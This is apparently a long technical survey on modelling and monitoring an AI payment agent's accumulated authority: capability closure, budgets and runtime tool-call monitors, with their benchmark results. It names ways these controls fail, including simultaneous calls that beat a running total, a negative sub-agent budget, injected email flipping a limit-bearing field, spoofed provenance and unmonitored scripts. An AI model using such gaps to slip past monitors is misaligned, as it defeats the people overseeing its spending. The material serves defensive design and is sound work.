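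When an agent delegates work, the model must record where each permission came from. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), only a trusted host program can create new authority for a task, and a sub-agent receives a narrower share of the existing authority. Text in a malicious email may change what the agent asks for, but it cannot widen the task's authority. The model must still add any permissions the sub-agent has through its own account.

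Agents also have to divide allowances when they delegate. Suppose the payment agent can pay a supplier another $5,900 this month and asks a sub-agent to handle one invoice. If both have the full allowance, they can pay $11,800 between them. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, avoids this by subtracting the sub-agent's budget from the delegating agent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative one. The next version fixed the error.

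An agent can greatly extend its reach by influencing others. Parisel measures how far apart an agent's possible actions are within an organisation. In one worked example, the distance rises from about 0.055 to 0.219 when the calculation includes actions by others that the agent can influence. When those others are people, the model would also need an estimate of how often they follow the agent without checking, such as the result of the earlier test with false recommendations.

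In the March discussion, Kalpaka distinguishes access the agent uses directly from changes it leads people to make. If an employee widens access to a database on the agent's advice, the access stays open after the agent moves on to other work. Kalpaka therefore wants a person to review such changes. The model could help by recording which advice preceded each change, so the reviewer knows where to look.

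The model could record who can undo each operation and until when, or that nobody can, as with reading a confidential file. A company knows a good deal of this in advance about its own systems. Kalpaka and Nwaneri worry that people often recognise an irreversible action only afterwards, and that is true of some changes. In the June example, though, the agent scheduled a payment at 10:03 on 11 June and the batch sent it at 02:00 the next morning. If the payment system lets staff cancel scheduled payments, the company had almost 16 hours to stop this one.

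Uncertainty affects every other entry, so the model should record when each fact was last confirmed. A list of sub-agents from last week may be wrong today. If a payment request times out, the safe course is to count the money as spent until the bank confirms otherwise. *Agenra* likewise keeps the charge against a quota when a tool fails. But a series of failed payments could use up a supplier's monthly allowance without the supplier receiving anything, so someone has to correct the total later.

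An agent's ignorance is only a weak limit on what it can do with its authority. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that an agent may be unable to use its authority if the action required depends on a state of the world it doesn't know. For example, the payment agent might not know which of two codes opens a finance program. But its next email could contain the right code, so the model should still treat the program as reachable.

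### A month of payments to one supplier

The difference between these models shows when both problems occur in the same month. Suppose the payment system already takes bank details from supplier records. On the first of the month, an administrator lets the agent edit those records. The agent then pays eleven genuine invoices of $4,900 each from a new supplier. As before, v is the ability to edit records, p is the ability to schedule payments, and f is the forbidden ability to pay a party that no person has vetted.

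| Event | Limit on each payment | Declared against exercised | Closure | Monthly total for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator adds v | No flag | No flag | Flags f | No flag |
| Payments 1 to 10, total $49,000 | No flag | No flag | No new flag | No flag |
| Payment 11, total $53,900 | No flag | No flag | No new flag | Flags the payment |

The $5,000 limit catches neither problem because every payment is below it. Comparing declared with exercised authority also misses both, since the agent performs only operations the company approved.

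Closure catches the grant before the agent has edited anything, because v completes the rule for f. The eleventh payment adds no new capability. The monthly total shows nothing when the administrator adds v, because no money has moved. Before the eleventh payment, it shows that

49,000 + 4,900 = 53,900 > 50,000

and the monitor can send the payment to a person.

The total has to cover the right period. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is within the rules, but together they keep the service offline. RATION counts such actions from the user's request until the task ends. If the payment agent handles each invoice as a separate task, the count starts again each time and never reaches eleven. The company has to keep the total outside the task, for each supplier and month.

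A running total can also fail when an agent makes simultaneous calls. After nine payments the total is $44,100. If the agent requests the tenth and eleventh payments at the same moment, the monitor may check both against $44,100, calculate $49,000 each time and approve both. To prevent this, the monitor must reserve the money for the tenth payment before it checks the eleventh. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets for using language models. Its method reserves the highest likely cost before each call and refuses the call if the budget cannot cover it. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise reserves part of a limited authority before an agent acts on an outside system.

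Closure and a payment counter can affect each other, so running them side by side is not enough. The $50,000 limit applies only to new suppliers. Suppose a field in the supplier record shows whether a supplier is new, and a misleading email leads the agent to change that field to "established" after the tenth payment. The counter still shows the correct total but no longer applies the limit. The company needs a rule stating that editing this field can remove the monthly limit, and the model has to connect that rule to the payment total.

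Surapani and colleagues compare ten families of access control methods, none of which fully covers limits on accumulation. They consider such limits less urgent when one organisation runs a single agent with a fixed set of tools and no sub-agents. Their advice is about accumulated information. It is too lax for money, because the payment company's agent could fit that description exactly and still exceed the monthly limit.

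### The unit of authority

A fund can add up its positions in dollars, but Nwaneri asks what unit would let a company add up an agent's authority. Kalpaka considers a count of actions too noisy and notes that a count of resources misses how those resources combine. The discussion ended without an answer.

Counting resources is nevertheless a common starting point. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes methods that define the impact of an agent's actions as everything it can access in a permission graph. This count would rise by one whether the payment agent gained access to the payroll or the canteen menu.

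A model could also count the results an agent can choose between. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes such a measure for human power, in which someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. If the payment agent could bring about seven results and gained an eighth, its score would rise from about 2.81 bits to 3. The increase would be the same whether the eighth result was a new report format or a payment to a stranger. The measure treats all goals alike by design, which makes sense when the aim is to leave people free to pursue whatever they value, but a company has to distinguish harmful results from harmless ones.

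A result may also be possible whether or not the agent acts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues that measures based only on reachable states don't account for who brings those states about. If a clerk would pay any invoice the agent missed, the suppliers would get their money either way. The agent's authority over those payments is mostly its ability to change details such as the recipient or the date.

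*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a risk score between 0 and 1 for the damage its use could cause. Each action subtracts its resource's score from a fixed budget, and a sub-agent inherits the first agent's usage so far. Suppose the company gives the supplier records and the payment system a score of 0.01 each and sets the budget at 0.5. One edit and one payment use only 0.02, although together they can send money to a thief. A $49 payment also uses as much of the budget as a $4,900 one. The company could give f its own score, but it would have to discover f first.

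The idea of a risk budget is older than AI agents. In a 2004 report, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed basing access to secrets on the risk of each transaction. The report, quoted in The Washington Times (2004), says that handing someone a paper copy of a document is riskier than showing it to them once on a secure screen. According to FAS (2004), JASON wanted organisations to raise risk to its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)". Du and colleagues revive this approach for agents but note that few organisations have adopted it.

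Separate limits also let a monitor enforce them all without converting every quantity into one unit. RATION tracks each quantity separately and compares it with its own limit. The payment company could do the same, counting dollars for payments, employees for salary data and minutes for service interruptions. Forbidden results such as f need only a yes-or-no check.

A common unit of authority would help a company decide which of 200 agents to examine first. Without one, the company can rank one agent above another only if the first has at least as much authority by every measure. If one agent can pay more money and the other can read more salaries, somebody has to decide which matters more. A single score would still depend on that decision, but people reading the score might not know it.

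### Why a closure cannot count, expire or keep things in order

Dollars and dates have to stay outside the closure calculation because, in Spera's framework, a capability stays available once the agent has it, and using it does not consume it. He contrasts this with Petri nets, an older kind of model in which a step can use up its inputs.

The set also does not record how much the agent has paid. The company could define a separate capability for every possible total, such as "has paid this supplier $49,000", but that would require thousands of entries for each supplier, when it could add each payment to a running total.

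Expiry is difficult to represent because adding a capability never removes a result. Formally, if A ⊆ B, then cl(A) ⊆ cl(B). No rule can therefore express "after five o'clock, the agent loses v". Other software has to track the time, remove v from the starting set and recalculate the closure. It also has to keep the lasting results of what the agent did with v. If the agent used v to create a second supplier record with a false account number, and p still lets it pay that supplier, removing v without keeping that record would make the closure understate the risk to the company.

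The order of events can change their result too. If a clerk checks a supplier's account number and the agent then changes it and pays, the money goes to an unchecked account. If the agent changes the number first and the clerk checks it before the payment, the company has followed its rules. Both sequences involve the same three capabilities, so their closures are identical. To tell the sequences apart, the model has to record which version of the number the clerk checked.

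A practical model can still use closure for combinations and store totals, dates and versions alongside it. Every relevant change would update the stored values, and a new permission or rule would also require recalculating the closure.

### What computers can and cannot decide

No program can work out reachable authority for every possible access control system. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) considers systems that store access rights in a table, with users and programs as rows and the things they can access as columns. Commands can add or remove rights, users and objects. The paper proves that the safety question, whether a user or program could ever obtain a particular right, is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure always answers it correctly.

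*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof, in which a protection system imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can run any program. The rights in the access table represent the machine's memory, and someone obtains the forbidden right only if the machine reaches a certain state. No procedure can always answer the safety question, because such a procedure could also predict whether any program would reach a given state, which is impossible.

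The payment company's question can still be answered in principle if the system has a fixed number of users, objects and rights, because software can try every arrangement. The general proof relies on systems that can keep creating new users or objects, much as an agent may keep starting sub-agents. A cap on sub-agents therefore makes analysis possible as well as limiting damage. Trying every arrangement is still impractical for most real systems, since 40 rights that can each be on or off have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

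A company can also choose simpler rules. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one such system, the take-grant model, in the same year. Software can decide in linear time whether a system under this model is safe, so doubling the system's size roughly doubles the work. A user with a "take" right over another account can acquire that account's rights, and a user with a "grant" right can pass rights on. Two other rules cover creating objects and removing rights.

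Take-grant would suit the earlier example of a help-desk account that can take over an administrator's account and then read the payroll. It would not find the payment agent's problem, because its rules move existing rights between accounts. The rules cannot express that editing a record and scheduling a payment together produce a different ability, and they do not represent amounts.

Spera's closure handles the joint requirement and takes little computation. For each rule, the software counts the missing inputs and lowers the count whenever the agent gains one of them. When the count reaches zero, the software adds the rule's results. The count for f's rule starts at two, falls to one when the agent has p, and reaches zero when the administrator adds v.

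The number of steps in the calculation grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the most inputs any rule has. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with three inputs each, that is about 16,000 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. If engineers add a rule whose inputs are not all within the agent's reach, the software only has to check those inputs. Removing a rule may require a new calculation, but this takes no more steps than the original one. The company could therefore run the calculation after every change to the agent's permissions.

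Spera claims, apparently wrongly, that it is much harder to decide whether a given set is minimally unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but removing any one member would make it safe. He calls this problem coNP-complete, and almost all computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution. But software can test his definition quickly by calculating one closure for the whole set and one more with each member left out. That takes three closures for {v, p} and 41 for a set of 40 capabilities.

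Listing every minimally unsafe set can still take far too long. Suppose a forbidden result requires 20 steps, and the agent can complete each step with either of two capabilities. Then there are more than a million minimally unsafe sets of 20 capabilities. The company can check its agent without this list by calculating the closure of the permissions the agent has. The list would be useful mainly for planning which permissions never to grant together.

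Even experts can make mistakes when rights can be removed as well as added. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, found an error in one of the 1976 paper's proofs about restricted systems. The proof treated those systems as though removing rights could not affect the answer. A company that calculates closures without handling expiry separately would make a similar mistake.

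### Where the combination rules come from

A fast calculation is useful only if the rules describe the company's systems correctly. The company can get some rules from the engineers who maintain the payment system and may find others in the system's settings. It can also test its assumptions in a copy of the system, where an engineer could change the account number in a supplier record, schedule a one-dollar payment and see which account it reaches. Testing takes more work than reading the documentation, but it reveals behaviour the documentation leaves out.

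Software can suggest rules from logs. Spera's method looks for results that appear only when an agent already has several capabilities together, and that no single one of them explains. Combinations the agent has never used don't appear in the logs, so their rules can't be learned this way. Logs can also lead to false rules. If the agent has read an email before every payment, the software may produce a rule that paying requires reading an email, although a user could simply type the instruction. The abstract of Spera's paper states how many recorded runs would be enough to learn the rules, but its closing section treats that number as an open problem.

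Limits on quantities can also come from past behaviour. RATION sets its thresholds for tool calls and other activity from earlier runs of similar tasks, normally at a level that 95% of those runs stayed within. This is a reasonable way to detect unusual activity, but it would not produce the $50,000 limit, which comes from the finance manual. Du and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need someone to specify quantities or relationships between tools for the particular field.

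Any of these rules can become outdated. In the March discussion, another commenter, Andre Cytryn, notes that a fund's separate limits may be right when it sets them but wrong later, once its strategies rise and fall together. Nwaneri warns against software that continually adjusts limits to match an agent's recent behaviour, because many small changes could raise a limit to a level nobody would have approved at the start. Nwaneri would leave the adjustment to a person or process with no stake in the agent's performance, which costs more but prevents the agent's usual behaviour from determining its limits.

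A missing rule is more dangerous than an unnecessary one. If the company adds an unnecessary rule, the model flags a harmless permission and somebody complains. If the company leaves out the rule for f, the calculation reports no forbidden result, and the administrator may be more willing to grant v because the software found no problem. The same gap would affect every other agent with those two permissions.

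The company can reduce this risk by calculating the closure twice, first with only the rules it has confirmed and then with the rules it suspects added. If f appears in both results, the administrator should refuse the grant or add a check. If f appears only in the second, someone needs to test the suspected rule before the administrator decides. For the payment agent, that may only require asking the engineers where the payment system gets its account numbers.

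## Checking each call against the accumulated state

A runtime monitor checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. To catch accumulated authority, the monitor has to evaluate the call together with what has already happened, because calls that each look ordinary can cause harm together. The monitors researchers have built differ mainly in how much information they keep from one call to the next.

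### The check before a call runs

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as a cycle that repeats for every call. Suppose the payment company's monitor has recorded that supplier 2207's account number changed on 2 June and that nobody has confirmed the new one. The agent now asks to pay that supplier $4,850.

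1. The monitor intercepts the request and holds it, so the payment system has received nothing yet.
2. It projects the next state, which is what would be true if the payment went ahead. Money would be on its way to an unconfirmed account.
3. It tests the projected state against the company's policy, which forbids such payments.
4. It blocks the call or sends it to a person. If the policy had allowed the payment, the monitor would have let it run and saved the projected state as the current one.

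If s is the current state and t is the requested call, the projected state is s′ = Δ(s, t), where Δ describes what each tool does. The policy then maps s′ to a verdict. After a blocked call, the state remains s and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try something else.

The projection is only a prediction, since the payment could fail or a clerk could edit the record in the meantime. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) therefore have the monitor record each tool's result when it arrives. The payment system should still recheck the approval as it makes the payment, for the reasons Santos-Grueiro's tests showed.

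### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is observe the run so far and stop it. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. A run breaks such a rule at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair the violation.

Suppose the monitor has to decide after ten calls whether to stop the run. If the run could still end in a way that satisfies the policy, stopping it might interrupt an agent that was about to comply, so the monitor should wait until a violation is certain. Under some policies, a violation never becomes certain, so the monitor never has grounds to stop the run.

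The rule "never pay an unconfirmed account" is a safety property, but "a clerk must eventually confirm every changed account" is not, because the clerk could always confirm the account later. Xiao and colleagues' system keeps such a duty open, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session and records a failure if it remains undone. The company could also add a deadline to the rule, such as "before the next payment", so that a monitor can enforce it.

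Rules about what a report reveals are harder to enforce. A report reveals a salary if changing the salary would change the report, but a monitor can check only the run that happened. The company could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the agent read payroll totals from two different months, though this would block some harmless work.

A monitor's task is still easier than the question that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable, because the monitor only has to detect the call that would break the rule. But it gives no warning when an administrator grants a dangerous combination of permissions, and reacts only when the agent tries to use them.

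### What different monitors remember

The simplest monitors judge each call by itself. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) puts Progent, a rule language for tool calls by Shi, He and colleagues, in this group, although extra code could give its rules some memory. Solko-Breslin and colleagues list Progent among systems that change an agent's permissions as its situation changes. Both descriptions can be right, because a system can replace its rules during a run while each rule still examines only one call.

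*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed list of an agent's capabilities and limits. Software checks the passport before every call and refuses the call if it cannot find a valid passport or a matching policy. The paper's example passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. However, the decision procedure receives only the call, the passport and the policy. It can compare a $4,900 payment with the $5,000 limit, but unless other software supplies the day's total, it cannot detect that a sixth such payment would bring that total to $29,400.

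Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, records earlier calls and their results, so its rules can depend on the order of calls. One rule requires a shop's customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order, which must belong to that customer. Agent-C can also look up current data, for example to check that a refund goes to the original payment method. If the model proposes a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C makes it generate another. A similar rule, which a closure cannot express, could require the payment agent to get a clerk's confirmation after the latest change to an account and before the next payment.

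Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor stores the probability of each fact. Suppose file A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, so an agent runs it through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then adds file B, which has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and asks to send the result to an outside company.

If these chances were independent, file A would still be sensitive after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file with probability

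0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the redaction tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that file A contains. In the worst case, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.1, and never at the same time as file B, which gives

0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it lets the file through under the first calculation and blocks it under the second. Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for large runs, so the monitor uses an approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it.

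NEXUS, by Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), checks a plan of several calls before any of them runs. It tracks the sensitive items exposed, the permissions involved, the number of unsafe attempts and the total cost across a session. It can allow a plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or return it to the agent for revision.

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, checks the whole run against written contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisation information, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. If a contract fails, the report shows whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault. ContrAgent also keeps counts and totals, and its checking time per call does not grow with the length of the run.

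The totals in NEXUS and ContrAgent cover only one session, so neither would by itself detect when payments from separate sessions add up to more than a monthly limit.

### Results from tests

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies 77.4% of the time without Agent-C and 100% with it. With GPT-5, the figure rose from 83.7% to 100%. Agent-C never releases a call that breaks its rules, so the 100% shows mainly that the rules matched the policies.

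The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. Part of this gain may come from tasks that agents would previously have finished by breaking a rule and now finish properly, which still benefits a company.

ContrAgent compares lost work and prevented violations most directly. Xiao and colleagues used SOPBench, which has tasks from seven fields such as banking and healthcare, each with a written procedure. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it was stopped from completing.

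| Control | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

Prompting and the second model made the agent much safer, but they also stopped a lot of permitted work. The gap grew with the number of rules. For tasks with ten or more, agents with the procedure in their prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent kept success at 77% or higher in every group of tasks. Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for grading, so the test measures how well ContrAgent enforces correct rules, which a company would first have to write. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting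 point for ContrAgent.

The clearest evidence that session memory helps comes from NEXUS. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 sessions, 95 of which became unsafe only over several steps. Without session memory, NEXUS missed the critical step in all 95. With it, NEXUS caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions. But the researchers wrote the sessions themselves, and 25 harmless sessions are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

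NEXUS did less well on 200 plans written without reference to its rules. Of the 35 that it should have allowed, it blocked three and asked for confirmation of 13. Its main benchmark has 428 examples, but the training, validation and test sets have 300, 63 and 128, which add up to 491. The discrepancy is unexplained, but either a figure is wrong or some examples are in more than one set.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues' approximation blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the limit, and almost none below it. In one comparison, an ordinary monitor, which first rounds each probability to yes or no, blocked only 72% of the actions above the limit. These results show that the approximation is accurate, but they don't show that it prevents real leaks. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out the more complex runs because they could not calculate the exact answer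 for those runs.

Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty for talking an agent into forbidden actions. Participants succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that fixed rules hold even when a model can be persuaded. But a policy that refused every call would also stop every attempt, so the result has to be weighed against how much legitimate work the policy allows. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, develops the system.

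Most of these monitors add little delay. NEXUS typically takes 0.2 milliseconds per plan, ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds per call on recorded runs, and the Open Agent Passport takes 53 milliseconds. The probabilistic monitor averaged 221 and 303 milliseconds on its two sets of agent tasks. By comparison, GPT-4o took about 1,200 milliseconds to judge a plan in Hossain and colleagues' tests, though it was more accurate than NEXUS.

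### Replaying recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings from existing benchmarks rather than running new agents. They used MonPoly, an established program for checking sequences of events against rules. Most of the recordings came from AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious text can misdirect an agent, and from STAC, a collection of 483 harmful sequences of calls.

Five general rules each require approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC sequences and 70.1% of the AgentDojo runs in which an attack on GPT-4o had succeeded. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

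The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule. MonPoly was only recognising types of action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have worked as well. In the banking tasks, where moving money is routine, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs.

More specific rules worked better. For example, a rule can flag only payments to someone who does not appear in earlier account data, rather than every payment.

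| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unfamiliar payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: sending or sharing anything | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email to an unfamiliar recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The samples of harmless runs are small, with 25 in banking and 46 in office work. When Kekatos and colleagues pooled recordings from many models, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and 37 from 1,376 harmless office runs.

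These rules depend on a reliable record of where each value came from. When the researchers altered the recordings so that an unfamiliar payee looked familiar, MonPoly stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs it had caught. They then changed the rule to accept a value only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. This prevented every such missed detection in the test and caused no extra false alarms, though it would not help if the system that answered the lookup was compromised.

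An alarm also has to come early enough. In the AgentDojo runs, a rule gave a warning before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, only at that call in another 17.7%, and not at all in the rest. In the STAC sequences, early warnings were much rarer, at 11.8%, because the danger usually appeared in the last step.

Recordings cannot show what an agent would have done after a block. It might have found a permitted way to finish the task, given up or tried something worse. The 29.3% does not measure lost work, because nobody knows how many of those tasks would have failed.

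They also cannot show whether a person would have approved an action. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so cannot approve anything. Only three of the 483 STAC sequences contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, where agents must ask customers before changing anything, 52.5% of runs contain an approval, but those runs do not include attacks.

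The recordings from AgentDojo and STAC also lack clock times, so they cannot be used to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules on logs they wrote themselves, which shows that MonPoly applies the rules correctly but not how often the rules would help. They propose that future recordings include 12 details about each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, data source, approval, session, the state before and after it, and how far its source can be trusted. Even with these details, recordings of single tasks would not show an agent gaining permissions over several months.

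ContrAgent had far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo recordings, flagging only 0.8% of harmless tasks, and it reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. But Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate recipients for each task from the benchmark's reference answers. The payment company has no such list for future tasks, so it should expect results somewhere between those of the two studies.

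### What the monitors leave out

The next table compares these designs against the ten items that a model of combined authority has to record. "Yes" means the design can record the item during a run, and "partly" means it can record only some of it. The MonPoly column includes the timed rules that Kekatos and colleagues tried on their own logs.

| What to record | Open Agent Passport | Agent-C | Probabilistic monitor | NEXUS | ContrAgent | MonPoly |
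|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint dependencies | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Current state | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Expiry and context of grants | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Origin and sensitivity of data | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Delegation | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Rules of outside systems | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
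| Influence on people | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Running totals | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversibility | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Uncertainty | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

On Kekatos and colleagues' description, Progent would score much like the Open Agent Passport.

None of these monitors covers the agent's influence on people. If a clerk pays an invoice because the agent recommended it, the payment is not a tool call by the agent, so the monitor does not check it.

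Joint dependencies rate at most "partly" because someone has to write a rule for each dangerous combination, and the monitor detects the combination only when the agent is about to complete it. No monitor can detect on its own that an update has changed how the payment system uses supplier records. In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' design, for example, an engineer would have to change the description of what the payment tool does.

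Coverage of delegation is also limited. ContrAgent can record that one agent has read data written by another, but that record does not show what the second agent is permitted to do.

### Missing rules and unseen calls

Even simple monitoring rules can contain mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor recognised approvals by looking for certain strings of letters in tool names. One string was "ack", short for "acknowledge", but "Slack" contains the same letters. Adding a user to the messaging service Slack therefore counted as an approval and stopped the later rules in that run from triggering. When the researchers corrected this and a related error, the detection rate rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

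The choice of rules can matter more than the software that applies them. On R-Judge, a set of safe and unsafe agent records, Kekatos and colleagues' five rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe cases. They argue that other rule-based checkers would do no better, because most of the harm is in the meaning of the text. But NEXUS caught 84% of nearly the same cases using rules alone, and ContrAgent caught 87% with contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks.

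The Open Agent Passport partly compensates for missing rules by refusing any capability that no policy covers. An administrator then hears about the gap from a frustrated user. Refusing by default does not help when the agent has permission for every call but no rule covers the combination.

Some actions never reach the monitor, such as those of a script the agent writes and runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider such scripts impossible to model in advance. Uchibeke's design depends on the surrounding software to submit every call for checking, and he recommends combining it with a sandbox. The system that carries out the action should also enforce the most important limits. If the payment system refuses unconfirmed accounts, the limit applies whether the request comes from a tool call, a script or a clerk.

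### Blocked work and tired reviewers

The SOPBench results show that a monitor with accurate rules need not stop much useful work. The explanation for a refusal also matters. If ContrAgent rejects a refund and tells the agent to check the refund policy first, the agent can correct its mistake and continue. In the healthcare tasks, though, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent received the explanation but did not try again.

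If a company's rules are less accurate, sending every doubtful call to a person may produce more requests than that person can review carefully. NEXUS asked for confirmation of 121 of the 200 plans in the harder test, although only 54 needed it. (Hossain and colleagues' text gives 96, but their results table adds up to 121.) If the payment agent ran 100 harmless tasks a day under Kekatos and colleagues' general rules for banking, a clerk would get about 79 unnecessary requests a day. Anthropic's hired testers were missing most dangerous commands well before their 79th prompt.

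The probabilistic monitor could cause the same problem on long runs. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the monitor would have to stop everything that follows. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that asking the user whenever the calculation gets too hard could cause approval fatigue.

Giving a monitor more memory can reduce the number of questions it asks. With a record of which accounts a clerk has confirmed, it can let most payments through, whereas a monitor that checks only the current call has to ask about every payment or none.

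### When to ask a person

A person's decision is most valuable just before an irreversible action. But irreversibility alone is too broad a test, because sending an email is irreversible too, and a support agent may send hundreds a day. The monitor should refer an irreversible action to a person when it also involves something new, such as an unfamiliar recipient, a changed account or a kind of data the agent has not sent before.

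For the payment agent, this means asking the clerk at the first payment to a changed account rather than at the edit. The edit is easy to reverse until money goes to the new account, and some suppliers that change their details will never send another invoice. If one of the 38 payments in the 12 June batch was going to a changed account, the clerk would get one question that night instead of 38. Once the clerk had confirmed the account, later payments to it would need no approval until someone changed it again.

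Two other situations justify a question even if the action is familiar. One is a call that would exceed a limit, such as a payment that takes a new supplier's monthly total over $50,000. The other is a call whose safety depends on a fact the monitor cannot establish, such as whether an earlier payment that timed out went through.

The question should cover the exact action. Kekatos and colleagues propose that each approval apply to one payee and one amount, and that a new payee always require explicit confirmation. The clerk should also see what has changed and where the new details came from. The clerk should then check those details with the supplier, using a phone number from an older record. If nobody answers, the payment should wait, since a late payment is easier to put right than a stolen one.

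A scheduled review of the agent's access on 30 June would come too late for this decision, because the money would have been gone for 18 days. A change to the agent's permissions or a connected system should also trigger an immediate review.

Scheduled reviews are still necessary for access that triggers no events. The pilot's forgotten role for reading the payments archive is not used for any calls, changes nothing and exceeds no limit, so no monitor would flag it.

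It is unclear how well people would answer these rarer questions. Hossain and colleagues leave human evaluation of NEXUS's explanations and suggested revisions to future work, and the Open Agent Passport's published software does not yet include the option to ask a person. The company could find out by repeating its test with false recommendations planted among the real ones, and could ask fewer questions if clerks start approving the false ones.
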